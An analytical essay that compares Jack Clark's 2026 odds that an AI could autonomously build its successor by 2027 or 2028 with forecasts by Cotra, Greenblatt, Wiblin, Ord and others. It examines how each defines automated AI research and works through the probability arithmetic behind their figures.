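# Jack Clark's odds that AI will build its own successor by 2027 or 2028, compared with other forecasts

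## What Jack Clark forecast in May 2026

Automated AI research is research and engineering that AI systems do, with few or no people involved, to produce better AI systems. The leading AI companies already hand a growing share of this work to their own models. If the models could do all of it, each system could design and build a better one, which could then do the same. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Some of them expect it to lead to an intelligence explosion, a large and rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. RSI does not guarantee an explosion, since a system might take a long time to build its successor or build one that is only slightly better.

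Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and writes a newsletter on AI research called Import AI. In *Import AI 455*, published on 4 May 2026, he put the chance that an AI system can build its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by the end of 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. He called this a reluctant view because he was not sure that society was ready for the consequences. Although he works at an AI company, he drew mainly on public information: research papers and the products that AI companies had released.

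### The wording

Clark gives this forecast twice, in slightly different terms. At the start of the essay he gives odds of "60%+" that by the end of 2028 there will be a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end he gives odds of "~60%" that "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

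The two percentages differ only slightly, but the change in the event could matter more. "Could plausibly" leaves room for a system that experts judge capable before anyone has seen it succeed, while "is able to" requires firmer evidence. The opening version also covers any AI system, so a small, cheap model that trained its own replacement might count. The closing version rules that out, and Clark expects a small-scale result of that kind to come first. He thinks a model could train its successor from end to end within a year or two, certainly as a proof of concept below the frontier. He says frontier models may be harder because they cost far more and are the product of a great many people's work. The closing version fits that distinction and would be easier to check, which makes it the better statement of what he is forecasting.

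In both versions, Clark forecasts what a model will be able to do, so a company could have such a model and still keep its human researchers in charge of the work.

Neither version requires the successor to be better than its parent. Clark added that condition a few days later in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He said it was "more likely than not" that, by the end of 2028, a person could tell a system to make a better version of itself and it would do so completely autonomously. In *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, The Decoder also took him to mean a more powerful successor. That is the natural reading, since a model that could only reproduce itself would not start the loop that worries him.

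### Clark's reasons

Most of the essay surveys benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models. Clark grants that every benchmark has flaws and rests his case on the trend across all of them. Much of that trend concerns software, because AI systems consist of it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Clark's figures run from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in the first months of 2026. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, and it may finish them much faster than a person would. Many of an AI researcher's chores, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person a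 few hours, so they fall within that range. Clark concludes that AI can already automate vast parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, and that it is greatly speeding up the people who build AI. Unlike other forecasters, he does not estimate the coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers (2x means twice as fast).

| Test | What the AI has to do | Earlier best result | Best result Clark cites |
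|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real problems in published software | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | About 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training-speed test | Make the training of a small language model run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |

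Engineering skill would not be enough if AI research also depends on new ideas, but Clark thinks it depends on them less than people suppose. He names the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as one of the rare ideas that changed the field. Most progress, he says, comes from taking a system that works, making it larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. He thinks an AI with little imagination could do that and improve itself, only more slowly. Still, he believes that research needs some creativity and unorthodox insight, and that AI had not yet shown these in a transformative way, so he puts the odds for 2027 at only 30%. Part of what he found missing is what researchers call research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. In May he saw only faint signs of creativity. A team of mathematicians had used a Google model on around 700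 problems from the list left by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, of which they considered one mildly interesting. Clark also could not think of a comparable machine insight in the ten years since Move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, and he counted that as weak evidence against his own forecast.

The scores are good evidence for his claim about engineering but weaker evidence about research, because most of these tests give the model a measure of success and a problem that somebody else has chosen. PostTrainBench, which Clark also cites, is closer to the event he is forecasting. It tests how well an AI can improve a small, partly trained language model by training it further. In April 2026 the best systems scored between 25% and 28%, compared with 51% for the versions human researchers had made. Clark reasonably called this "already quite meaningful", but AI was still at about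 half the human level, on models far smaller than the ones he has in mind.

Clark does not show how he calculated 30% or 60% from the scores. The odds are his own well-informed judgement, and a reader could accept every figure in the table and still arrive at different odds.

### What the two numbers imply

Both percentages are cumulative, so the 60% chance that the event happens by the end of 2028 includes the 30% chance for 2027. Clark's wording for the lower figure is ambiguous. Pressed for "a 2027 probability", he says 30%, which could mean the chance during 2027 alone or at any time up to the end of it. The two readings are nearly equivalent because he does not expect the event in 2026.

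Odds that double in twelve months may look as if Clark expects something dramatic in 2028. The arithmetic is tamer. Out of 100 imagined futures, 70 reach the end of 2027 without the event, and in 30 of those 70 it happens during 2028. The chance that it happens in 2028, if it has not happened by then, is therefore

(60 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 30 / 70 ≈ 43%.

| Period | Chance that it happens in this period | Cumulative probability at the end | Chance if it has not happened earlier |
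|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2026 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| 2027 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2028 | 30% | 60% | 43% |
| After 2028, or never | 40% | | |

So the chance for a single year rises from 30% in 2027 to 43% in 2028, which is well short of double. If Clark had thought 2028 no more promising than 2027, the second year would have added 30% of the remaining 70 points, or 21, for a total of 51%. So 21 of the 30 points he adds for 2028 come from allowing another year, and only nine reflect a belief that AI will be better placed by then. The result depends somewhat on how the plus sign in "60%+" is read. If Clark had 65% in mind, the chance for 2028 would be 35/70, or 50%.

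Many forecasters instead publish a median date, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Clark doesn't give one, but his probabilities imply a median between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. If the cumulative probability rises evenly through 2028, it reaches 50% around the end of August.

Clark leaves a 40% chance that the event will not happen by the end of 2028. If it hasn't, he writes, he will infer "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm", which human invention would have to overcome. A forecaster who expected steady progress would keep the 43% for 2029 or raise it, but Clark would presumably lower it. Taken literally, his remark means that the 60% is roughly his confidence that present methods are good enough at all. He expects the result by the end of 2028 if they are, but the wait could be of any length if they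 are not. People who give similar odds for 2028 may therefore disagree sharply with him about the 2030s.

### Later statements

Clark kept returning to the question of creativity in the newsletter. In *Import AI 467*, he described a trial in which AI agents handled the engineering for two unpublished research projects but wrote papers that the projects' human authors rejected. He called this a somewhat bearish signal for short timelines. In the same issue, he reported that an OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. He thought this could be a sign of creative intuition, but he did not change his odds.

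On 12 October 2026, Clark brought his forecast forward. He wrote in *Import AI 476*, "I now think it's more likely we'll see full RSI become possible in 2027" (Clark, 2026). He had previously thought 2028 more likely. His reasons were the year's advances in mathematics and the results of TasteVal, a new benchmark of research taste on which the best model outdid human experts. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) pointed out that the models in that test did not have to choose a research problem or train a new AI, both of which a full cycle of self-improvement would require.

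Clark refers to the May essay just before the new sentence, which seems to be about the same event. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published by the institute Clark heads, also uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that this is not inevitable.

It is harder to tell how far the odds moved, because Clark attached no percentages. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) and Exame both reported that he now expected self-improving AI a year earlier than before. Moving the whole forecast forward by a year would mean a 60% chance by the end of 2027, twice the May figure, but his words are also compatible with a much smaller change. In May he had given 2027 and 2028 about 30 percentage points each, with the plus sign in his forecast making 2028 the likelier year. A shift to 35 points for 2027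 and 25 for 2028 would be enough to reverse that order. If he meant that the event is now more likely than not by the end of 2027, his figure for that date has risen from 30% to above 50%.

Five days after that issue, he gave a lecture at the meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. Introducing the text in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) said the world is in the early stages of the singularity, his word for a time when science and technology advance too fast for people to keep up. That claim is about the pace of science as a whole, and the lecture contains no odds on AI building its successor. Clark also gave none in *Import AI 482*, where he discussed the software that Chinese developers would need for AI that builds itself. The May percentages are therefore still the ones to compare with other forecasts, though Clark would now put the 30% for 2027 higher.

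## What event each forecast is about

Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 60% chance that some AI system will have trained a better version of itself without help by the end of 2028, and a 25% chance that an AI company could by then dismiss its researchers with little effect. If one publishes the 60% and the other the 25%, both under the heading of automated AI research, readers will wrongly think they disagree by 35 percentage points.

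In "Six Milestones for AI Automation", a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, METR forecaster Ajeya Cotra writes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, cites a survey that found an even larger difference between definitions. In 2023, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. A machine that outperforms humans at every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap comes from the wording.

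### Taking the humans away

Cotra bases her definitions on how far output in a sector of the economy would fall after removing all the humans. In farming, the loss has always been 100%, because ploughs and combine harvesters do not work by themselves. Adequacy is the point at which the loss first drops below 100%, because the machines can make some progress alone, however slowly. Parity comes when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people. Supremacy comes when removing the people would raise output. Computer chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner can at best defer to the program on every move.

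AI can be very useful for research without being adequate to do it alone. Cotra points out that farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but would fall to zero without farmers. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. An AI company could likewise rely on AI for most of its code and still be unable to continue without its staff. When she wrote, Cotra thought AI research was in roughly that state, and that agents left to themselves would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not certain, because tens of thousands of agents producing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. Nobody would hand research over to barely adequate AIs, so this milestone could pass unnoticed.

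She gets six milestones by applying the three thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production. Production covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else AI systems need to exist. Clark's forecast is about research, so his event could happen while people still built every data centre.

In her forecasts for 2026, also on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra used another milestone, (near) full automation. The leading AI company reaches it when firing all its technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, a figure she describes as pretty arbitrary. She imagines that human researchers would still set broad goals at that point for thousands of AI agents, which would run the experiments themselves.

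In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt sets a stricter limit of about 5%. He also restates parity more concretely, as the point at which the leading company would do better to fire everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research than to go back to the AI of 2020.

To compare these tests, let B be the company's pace of progress with both people and AI, A its pace with AI alone, and H its pace with people alone.

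| Milestone | Test | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI alone makes some progress | A > 0 |
| Parity | Losing the AI costs more than losing the people | A > H |
| Full automation (Cotra) | Firing the technical staff slows progress by less than 25% | A > 0.75 B |
| Full automation (Greenblatt) | Firing the staff slows progress by only about 5% | A ≈ 0.95 B |
| Supremacy | Progress speeds up when the people leave | A > B |

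The table lists the events from weaker to stronger, although full automation doesn't strictly require parity. If B is 100, A is 30 and H is 20, the company has reached parity but is a long way from full automation, because firing its staff would still slow it by 70%. If A is instead 80 and H is 90, the company meets Cotra's test for full automation without having reached parity. That is possible on paper but hard to imagine, because an AI that could do so much alone ought to speed people up by more than the 11% those numbers imply. Cotra herself places her full automation somewhat beyond parity.

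Choosing between parity and full automation as the threshold makes little difference to Greenblatt's forecast. He gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and full automation, as he defines it, about 26%. Choosing adequacy would matter more, because Cotra guesses that AI research will need another couple of years to get from adequacy to parity, and then less than a year to reach supremacy.

### Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI

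The AI Futures Project uses different milestones. The first is Automated Coder, which it describes as an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The formal test is less demanding. If the company had the AI today, the AI working alone would have to match the output of the human coders working without AI, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. This compares A with H for a single kind of work, so Automated Coder amounts to parity for coding. The project's forecasters now describe it in almost those terms, as the point where the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

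A company with an Automated Coder would still need people to decide which experiments to run. The project's next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, also requires research taste, meaning that the AI must choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff whose researchers all matched the company's best. It must do so using 1% of the company's computing power for that work. The project regards human researchers as obsolete after this milestone, which puts it at the demanding end of Cotra's scale.

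Forecasters disagree about whether Automated Coder will come before parity in AI research. Greenblatt gives Automated Coder a higher probability than parity in every year he covers. A reader of the Redwood Research post had expected parity to come first and asked him why. The reader's order makes sense if Automated Coder means that human coders have nothing left to contribute. Parity allows people to remain better at many subtasks, so AI could contribute more than a company's whole staff while some programmers were still needed. Under the formal test, though, Greenblatt's order is more plausible. Coding is one of the things AI does best, while parity across all of AI research also depends on taste and judgement. Greenblatt finds AI quite bad at these in many domains, and thinks they are improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent. His order is still a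 forecast about which skills will arrive first, and neither milestone logically requires the other.

Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is much broader. The term means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including many that have nothing to do with AI research. Forecasters who use the term apply different tests:

- The AI Futures Project imagines giving the system a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must then be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once.
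- Greenblatt adds that a company should prefer the AI to the best human expert in any reasonably important field of research and development, leaving physical work aside.
- Cotra wants a system that achieves ambitious long-term goals in every domain better than the world's leading expert, at a comparable cost in time and money. It would have to be a better physicist than Einstein and a better statesman than Kissinger.

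Greenblatt worries that the 95% test is weaker than the AI Futures Project intended. His concern is reasonable, because the 5% of jobs that the test leaves out could include those of all the world's top scientists.

In practice, TED-AI should come after Automated Coder and parity in AI research. It is less clear whether it would come before or after supremacy. An AI could make human AI researchers useless while still being mediocre at law, and an AI that only equalled the best researchers might still benefit from their help. No reading of Clark's event requires TED-AI, because a model can train another model without excelling at law or diplomacy.

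### Where Clark's event falls

Clark does not say how much a company would slow down without its staff, so his words support two readings that are far apart on Cotra's scale.

On the weaker reading, one autonomous training run that produced a better model would be enough. The sentence containing Clark's "~60%" supports this reading, since it requires only that a frontier model be able to train a successor, with no limit on cost and no minimum pace. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark also allows that uncreative systems could improve themselves, "albeit at a slower rate". In an Oxford lecture later that month, *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, Clark (2026) compared the event to a 3D printer that could print a finer print head for itself without any outside technology. A printer would need to do this only once to fit that description. He also described an AI that develops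 its own successor as "kicking off" recursive self-improvement, which makes the event the start of the process. In the lecture's list of dated predictions, AI systems can design their successors autonomously in December 2028, again with no mention of speed.

Building a successor is close to adequacy. If a frontier model trained a better one by itself, AI would have advanced the frontier without people at least once. But it might then get stuck, as Cotra expected of the agents she knew of, so one success would not prove that AI could keep research going. AI could also reach adequacy without building a complete successor, through agents that slowly improved training methods. The main practical difference is that people would notice a finished model.

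On the stronger reading, AI research continues at the pace of the frontier without people. Clark's opening forecast is of "no-human-involved AI R&D", and he says he is living in the time when AI research will be "end-to-end automated". He writes that if present trends continue, models may become creative enough to replace human researchers as a source of new ideas and advance the frontier themselves. He told Axios that people have so far had to come up with the ideas for improving the technology, and wondered what would happen if it could generate them itself.

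Clark gave 2027 only 30% because AI had yet to show much creativity, which is even better evidence of which event he means. If uncreative systems can already advance their own development, a lack of creativity is a weak reason to doubt that one of them could complete a training run, but a much better reason to doubt that AI could take over from human researchers.

On this reading, A would have to be about as large as B, which is well beyond parity and somewhere around Greenblatt's 5% test or supremacy. Clark never specifies the pace, so we have to infer it from the consequences he describes. He calls full automation a Rubicon, and in the lecture he expects the process that follows to transform the economy utterly. A model that improved itself at a tenth of the speed of a human team would be a remarkable scientific result, but it would not transform the economy any time soon.

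The sentence in which Clark gives his odds fits the weaker reading, but his argument for them fits the stronger one. He may have had something in between in mind, such as a system that can build one successor after another without trouble but is still slower than a company with researchers. Any system that meets the stronger reading also meets the weaker one, so if his 60% refers to the weaker event, his odds for the stronger event can be at most 60%. He has not said how much lower they might be. Cotra's guess of a couple of years between adequacy and parity suggests that the difference could be large.

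### A costly successor in 2028

Suppose that in November 2028 a frontier model works for several months without human help and trains a successor slightly better than itself. The run uses far more computing power than a human team would have needed for the same improvement. Suppose also that the company's pace of progress is 100 with both people and AI, 40 with people alone and 5 with AI alone.

| Milestone | Result | Reason |
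|---|---|---|
| Clark's event, weaker reading | Met | The model trained a better successor by itself |
| Adequacy | Met, if it can do so again | AI alone makes some progress |
| Automated Coder | Unclear | The model wrote all the code, but perhaps more slowly than human coders or with over 5% of the company's computing power |
| Parity | Missed | 5 is less than 40 |
| Full automation, either version | Missed | Firing the staff would slow progress by 95% |
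| Clark's event, stronger reading | Missed | Research without people would crawl |
| Supremacy | Missed | People still add a great deal |
| TED-AI | Missed | Human experts are still better at AI research |

Clark could fairly say that his forecast had come true, and Greenblatt could just as fairly say that full automation had not arrived.

Whether the system has reached parity depends on why the human teams are faster. H is their pace without AI, and by 2028 they may depend heavily on AI. If they would manage only 3 without it, the same system has reached parity, even though the company moves 20 times as fast with its staff as without them. Knowing that humans are still ahead is therefore not enough to settle a forecast of parity.

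### Forecasts with and without a pause

Forecasters who name the same milestone may still attach different conditions to it. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it, though they were previously inconsistent about this. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt says his forecasts account for ordinary regulatory obstacles but probably not for aggressive policies to slow AI, and that leaving out such policies may be a mistake.

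The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody intervenes, and there is a 20% chance of a pause that would rule it out. The overall chance is then

0.8 × 60% = 48%.

A forecaster who assumes no pause would publish 60%, and one who accounts for the chance of a pause would publish 48%, even though they agree about the technology and the politics.

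Clark attaches no condition to his odds, so the natural reading is that they cover everything that might happen, including a pause in AI development. But he seems to have given a pause little weight. In the Oxford lecture, he said that slowing AI down elegantly would probably be a good thing if it were possible, but he described a world with no coordinated slowdown and fierce competition. He also plans to blame current methods if the event has not happened by the end of 2028, and that inference would fail if governments had stopped the work. Import AI reported a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic. Asking for such tools is far from pausing, but it makes the possibility of a pause harder to leave out of a forecast.

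### Gaps between median dates

Readers often subtract one median date from another to estimate the gap a forecaster expects between two milestones. The result is usually too large because forecasts of this kind are skewed to the right, meaning that an event can arrive only a few years early but might be decades late.

As a made-up example, suppose the wait for parity has a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting five. The wait from parity to TED-AI has the same odds, regardless of how long parity took. Each wait has a median of one year. Together they last two years in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6), six years in 48% and ten years in 16%, so the median total is six years. The median date for TED-AI is therefore five years after the median date for parity, even though the wait from parity to TED-AI has a 60% chance of lasting only one year.

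Subtracting Greenblatt's median date for parity from his median date for TED-AI gives a gap of about 3.5 years, but he expects a median wait of only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. Part of the difference comes from that condition, since he thinks early parity tends to go with rapid progress afterwards. If parity came in mid-2028, he would expect a shorter wait.

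## Forecasts by individual researchers

Like Clark, several researchers have published odds based on their personal judgment of mixed evidence. They follow much the same benchmarks as he does, but most expect automated AI research to arrive later.

### Greenblatt's odds

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains his odds in more detail than the others. In April 2026 he put the chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028 at 30%, with a median date of early 2031. He put the chance of full automation, by his strict 5% test, at about 26%.

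*ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, an online summary of Greenblatt's post, gives his odds of parity as 7% by the end of 2026, 19% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2028. The 30% and the early-2031 median for parity match Greenblatt's post, but the 7% and 19% come only from the summary. The summary has at least one apparent error. It puts his median for TED-AI in mid-2032, roughly a year and a half after parity, but Greenblatt gives that difference as about 3.5 years.

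If the yearly figures are right, they imply a nearly constant chance per year. Should parity not arrive in 2026, the chance that it arrives in 2027 is

(19 − 7) / (100 − 7) ≈ 13%,

and the same calculation for 2028 gives 14%. Reaching 50% by early 2031 takes about 14% a year after that. The equivalent figures for Clark are 30% in 2027 and 43% in 2028. Greenblatt treats 2028 as an ordinary year on a long road, whereas Clark thinks present methods will probably either succeed by then or turn out to lack something.

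### From 25% to 15% and back

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the start of 2029 at about 25%. He lowered it to about 15% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought that progress in 2025 might be very fast, with models reaching a time horizon of eight hours by the time of this update. There was no such jump, though the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the long-run average of 210 days.

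He reasoned that before AI could automate research, it would have to succeed at month-long software tasks 80% of the time. He gave that a 25% chance by the start of 2028, because the length of the tasks AI could complete that reliably would have to double every 96 days. He expected it to take about two more years before AI could do all research engineering, the work of building and running experiments. Automating the rest of research might take another three to 18 months. Even if AI managed month-long tasks early, there would probably be too little time left to automate all research before 2029.

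Events early in 2026 led him to raise his odds of full automation to just under 30%. Claude Opus 4.5 had beaten his expectations, and Opus 4.6 beat them again a few months later. By then the time horizon appeared to have doubled about every 3.5 months during 2025. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take a person months or years. In one, Claude wrote a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) almost entirely by itself. He also expected companies to put much more computing power into training that year.

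Greenblatt's figure fell from 25% to 15% and then rose to 26% in little more than a year, so he ended with almost the same odds but over a year less before the deadline. He warns that his odds are not "reflectively stable", meaning that further thought can move them without any new evidence. A week of thinking had just moved them towards later dates. His forecast also moved later in the comments on Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project. He first gave a median of early 2031 for full automation, then said that he had looked more closely and now expected it slightly later.

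A reader of the same update found that extending the time-horizon trend brought 80% success on month-long tasks forward by only about six months, although Greenblatt's median for full automation had moved by two years. Greenblatt replied that he now also expected faster progress, more help from AI in speeding up research, and an earlier point at which each doubling of the horizon becomes easier than the last. Much of his revision therefore depended on his judgement about what will happen beyond the range of the measurements. Even so, his forecasts have changed by much less than they differ from Clark's, and none of the figures he gave between 2025 and April 2026 comes near 60%.

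### Work that is cheap to check

Greenblatt's forecast depends on a distinction between work that is easy to check and work that is not. If a computer can quickly test whether a program works, an AI can write tests, run the program, fix whatever fails and repeat for as long as necessary. A bad decision does little damage because the next round of tests exposes it. Easy checking also helps companies train the model, because reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts and so requires a way to identify them.

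He estimated that, by March 2026, public models had a 50% time horizon of between one month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. This was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tests, and he had expected only four times. He thought their horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

His estimate rests partly on his own trials. He gave AI agents two software projects that would take people three to 30 years of labour, along with guidance that took him an hour or two to write. In each project, the agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. One resulting program came close to beating a commercial product in some respects, although it had bugs and lacked some features.

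He also gave the agents an AI research task in which they had to improve something that people had already optimised well. They made as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each, and they wasted time waiting for experiments to finish. Results on this task were also easy to check, but that was not enough when the agents needed good ideas too.

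Most AI research is harder still. Nobody can repeat a full-scale training run hundreds of times to see which version works best. Smaller experiments are cheaper, but somebody has to choose which to run and interpret the results. Greenblatt's exceptions include writing a fast version of an experiment that a researcher has specified exactly, building simple internal tools and testing different prompts. He expects AI to speed up such work until the remaining work limits the company's progress. An AI would need research taste at least as good as that of the best human researchers to make better use of expensive experiments than they do. In April he thought this was at least several years away at the current rate of improvement.

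Greenblatt sees ways around this obstacle, though the argument alone would seem to justify odds well below 30%. He thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, where a very fast engineer with mediocre taste could help a lot. AI with moderately better taste could do months of such work alone, though people would still supply some of the ideas. An AI that was vastly better than people at work that takes few resources to check might also make progress in a different way, by running huge numbers of small experiments.

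A commenter on Redwood Research's post questioned what the large software projects had shown. The commenter argued that copying an existing product is easy to split into small pieces when the tests are already written. A large team could finish the job even if each member knew little about the whole and worked for only a few days, fixing some failing tests and leaving the rest to others. By that measure, the AI's horizon on these projects might be a few days or a week. Greenblatt broadly agreed but replied that AI working in relays like this could still speed up research a great deal.

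The objection makes the C compiler weaker evidence about research, because a project that depends on one person understanding the whole is hard to hand over every few days. The commenter still thought that even a more cautious reading of the trend suggested AI would strictly outperform people on computer-based projects within two to four years.

Greenblatt was still fairly cautious in August. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, includes his private estimate that AI was making labour in AI research about 1.7 times as productive. The project's forecasters also lowered one of their assumed growth rates, partly because he believed this benefit was growing more slowly than surveys of Anthropic's staff implied.

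### Cotra, Wiblin and Christiano

Ajeya Cotra's median for parity is early 2030, about a year before Greenblatt's. In her January forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, she gave near-full automation a 10% chance by the end of 2026. Near-full automation, as she defines it, is somewhat easier to reach than Greenblatt's full automation.

Other forecasters told her that 10% seemed a bit high, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does. Then, in February, the time horizon reached roughly 12 hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that 10% again felt about right. She knew of no reliable trend that would rule out automation soon. She also suspected that once AI could reliably do tasks of a week or two, it might be able to keep making progress on very large projects, because most long projects consist of shorter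 tasks. But research also requires judgement and creativity, and she still considered AI worse than people at both. She thought automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026.

In January, Cotra set tests for AI, and by August she judged that it was passing them 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she explains why this need not raise her odds of automated research. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI, and people she respects had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too optimistic about AI's progress. AI was well ahead of schedule in mathematics, but no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

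Cotra expects parity and her version of near-full automation to happen at similar times, so her two forecasts can be treated as points on one curve. If the chance per year is constant between those points, her implied probability is a little under 40% by the end of 2028. This figure is inferred from two separate forecasts, but it puts her closer to Greenblatt than to Clark.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives his forecast in words instead of percentages. In January 2026 he said that fully automated AI research in 2027 would shock him, that 2028 was imaginable, and that it began to feel plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he had moved his forecast a year earlier. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) called automation imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028 if current trends continue. AI agents had become useful about a year before he expected,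 AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone foresaw, and Anthropic had reported that its own models were speeding up its research.

He also had doubts because AI performs poorly on messy work, where feedback is slow and nobody has defined success. One of his examples was a Stockholm café that an AI had managed for two months. The AI had hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. The loss is weak evidence, since most new cafés fail under human owners too. The AI's odder mistakes, such as ordering 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, are stronger evidence. Running a research programme may be more like this kind of work than like fixing software, and Wiblin still saw a real chance that AI would not build its own successor until the mid-2030s.

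"Plausible" could mean 20% or 60%, so Wiblin may or may not agree with Clark about 2028. A statement by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government, is similarly ambiguous. In March 2026 he wrote in a personal capacity that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends", a remark Wiblin quotes with approval. That range runs from March 2027 to March 2030. Christiano was discussing transformative AI, which is broader than the automation of AI research, and a timeline can be consistent with trends without being likely. He added that there were no longer strong quantitative signs that such AI was far off.

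One participant in an online exchange between forecasters gave a similarly early forecast, with a median of the end of 2028 for automated AI research. That is a 50% chance by then, compared with Clark's 60%. This forecaster did not think a time horizon of one year would be enough, but expected partial automation to speed up the remaining work and saw some chance of another breakthrough along the way.

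### The case for later dates

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, expects a much longer wait. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published on 18 March, Ord (2026) puts his median for transformative AI at 2038. He means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years. He also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

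In his essay, Ord argues that a sensible forecaster should spread the probability over decades. Well-informed people from different fields have disagreed about AI for years, and a narrow range of dates implies that nearly everyone whose forecast falls outside it is wrong. His argument is a good objection to great confidence in any short period, including the two years in which Clark places 60% of his probability. It doesn't show where the middle of the range should be, though, and some of the disagreement comes from people forecasting different events.

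Ord explains his late dates in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. AI keeps mastering one benchmark after another, but nobody knows how many more abilities it needs. The growth of computing power may slow, because companies cannot keep multiplying their spending by ten or diverting chips from other uses. The largest recent gains came in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and there is little theory about how AI would become superhuman at anything else. Ord also doubts that coding is what holds AI research back. Researchers have to notice which problems matter and sometimes invent a new kind of system, and he had not seen AI do either.

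Ord and Greenblatt have similar doubts about checkable work, but the dates they draw from them are far apart. One reason is that Ord is forecasting when AI will have changed the pace of science in general, which could happen years after a model first builds its successor. Clark's 60% and Ord's 2038 are compatible if self-improvement soon levels off, as Ord thinks it may. Ord also told Wiblin in a July interview that transformative AI within nine months was possible, though unlikely. Clark brought his own forecast forward three months later.

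### Why Clark's figure is twice Greenblatt's

Clark and Greenblatt published their odds within about a month of each other, and both relied heavily on the time-horizon trend and the success of coding agents. Their forecasts differ in shape.

| | Clark's event | Parity, Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | About 0 | 7% |
| By the end of 2027 | 30% | 19% |
| By the end of 2028 | 60% | 30% |
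| Median date | During 2028 | Early 2031 |

Greenblatt put the chance for 2026 at 7% and Cotra put it at 10%, both higher than Clark's estimate. A year without parity would count slightly against Greenblatt's forecast, while Clark already assumes there will be none in 2026. If parity doesn't arrive that year and Greenblatt learns nothing else, his 30% for 2028 falls to (30 − 7) / (100 − 7), or about 25%.

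Differing definitions may account for some of the gap between Clark's and Greenblatt's forecasts, depending on what Clark means by building a successor. If he means that research would continue at full pace without people, the right comparison is with Greenblatt's 26% for full automation. The two forecasts then differ by 34 percentage points, and none of that gap comes from definitions.

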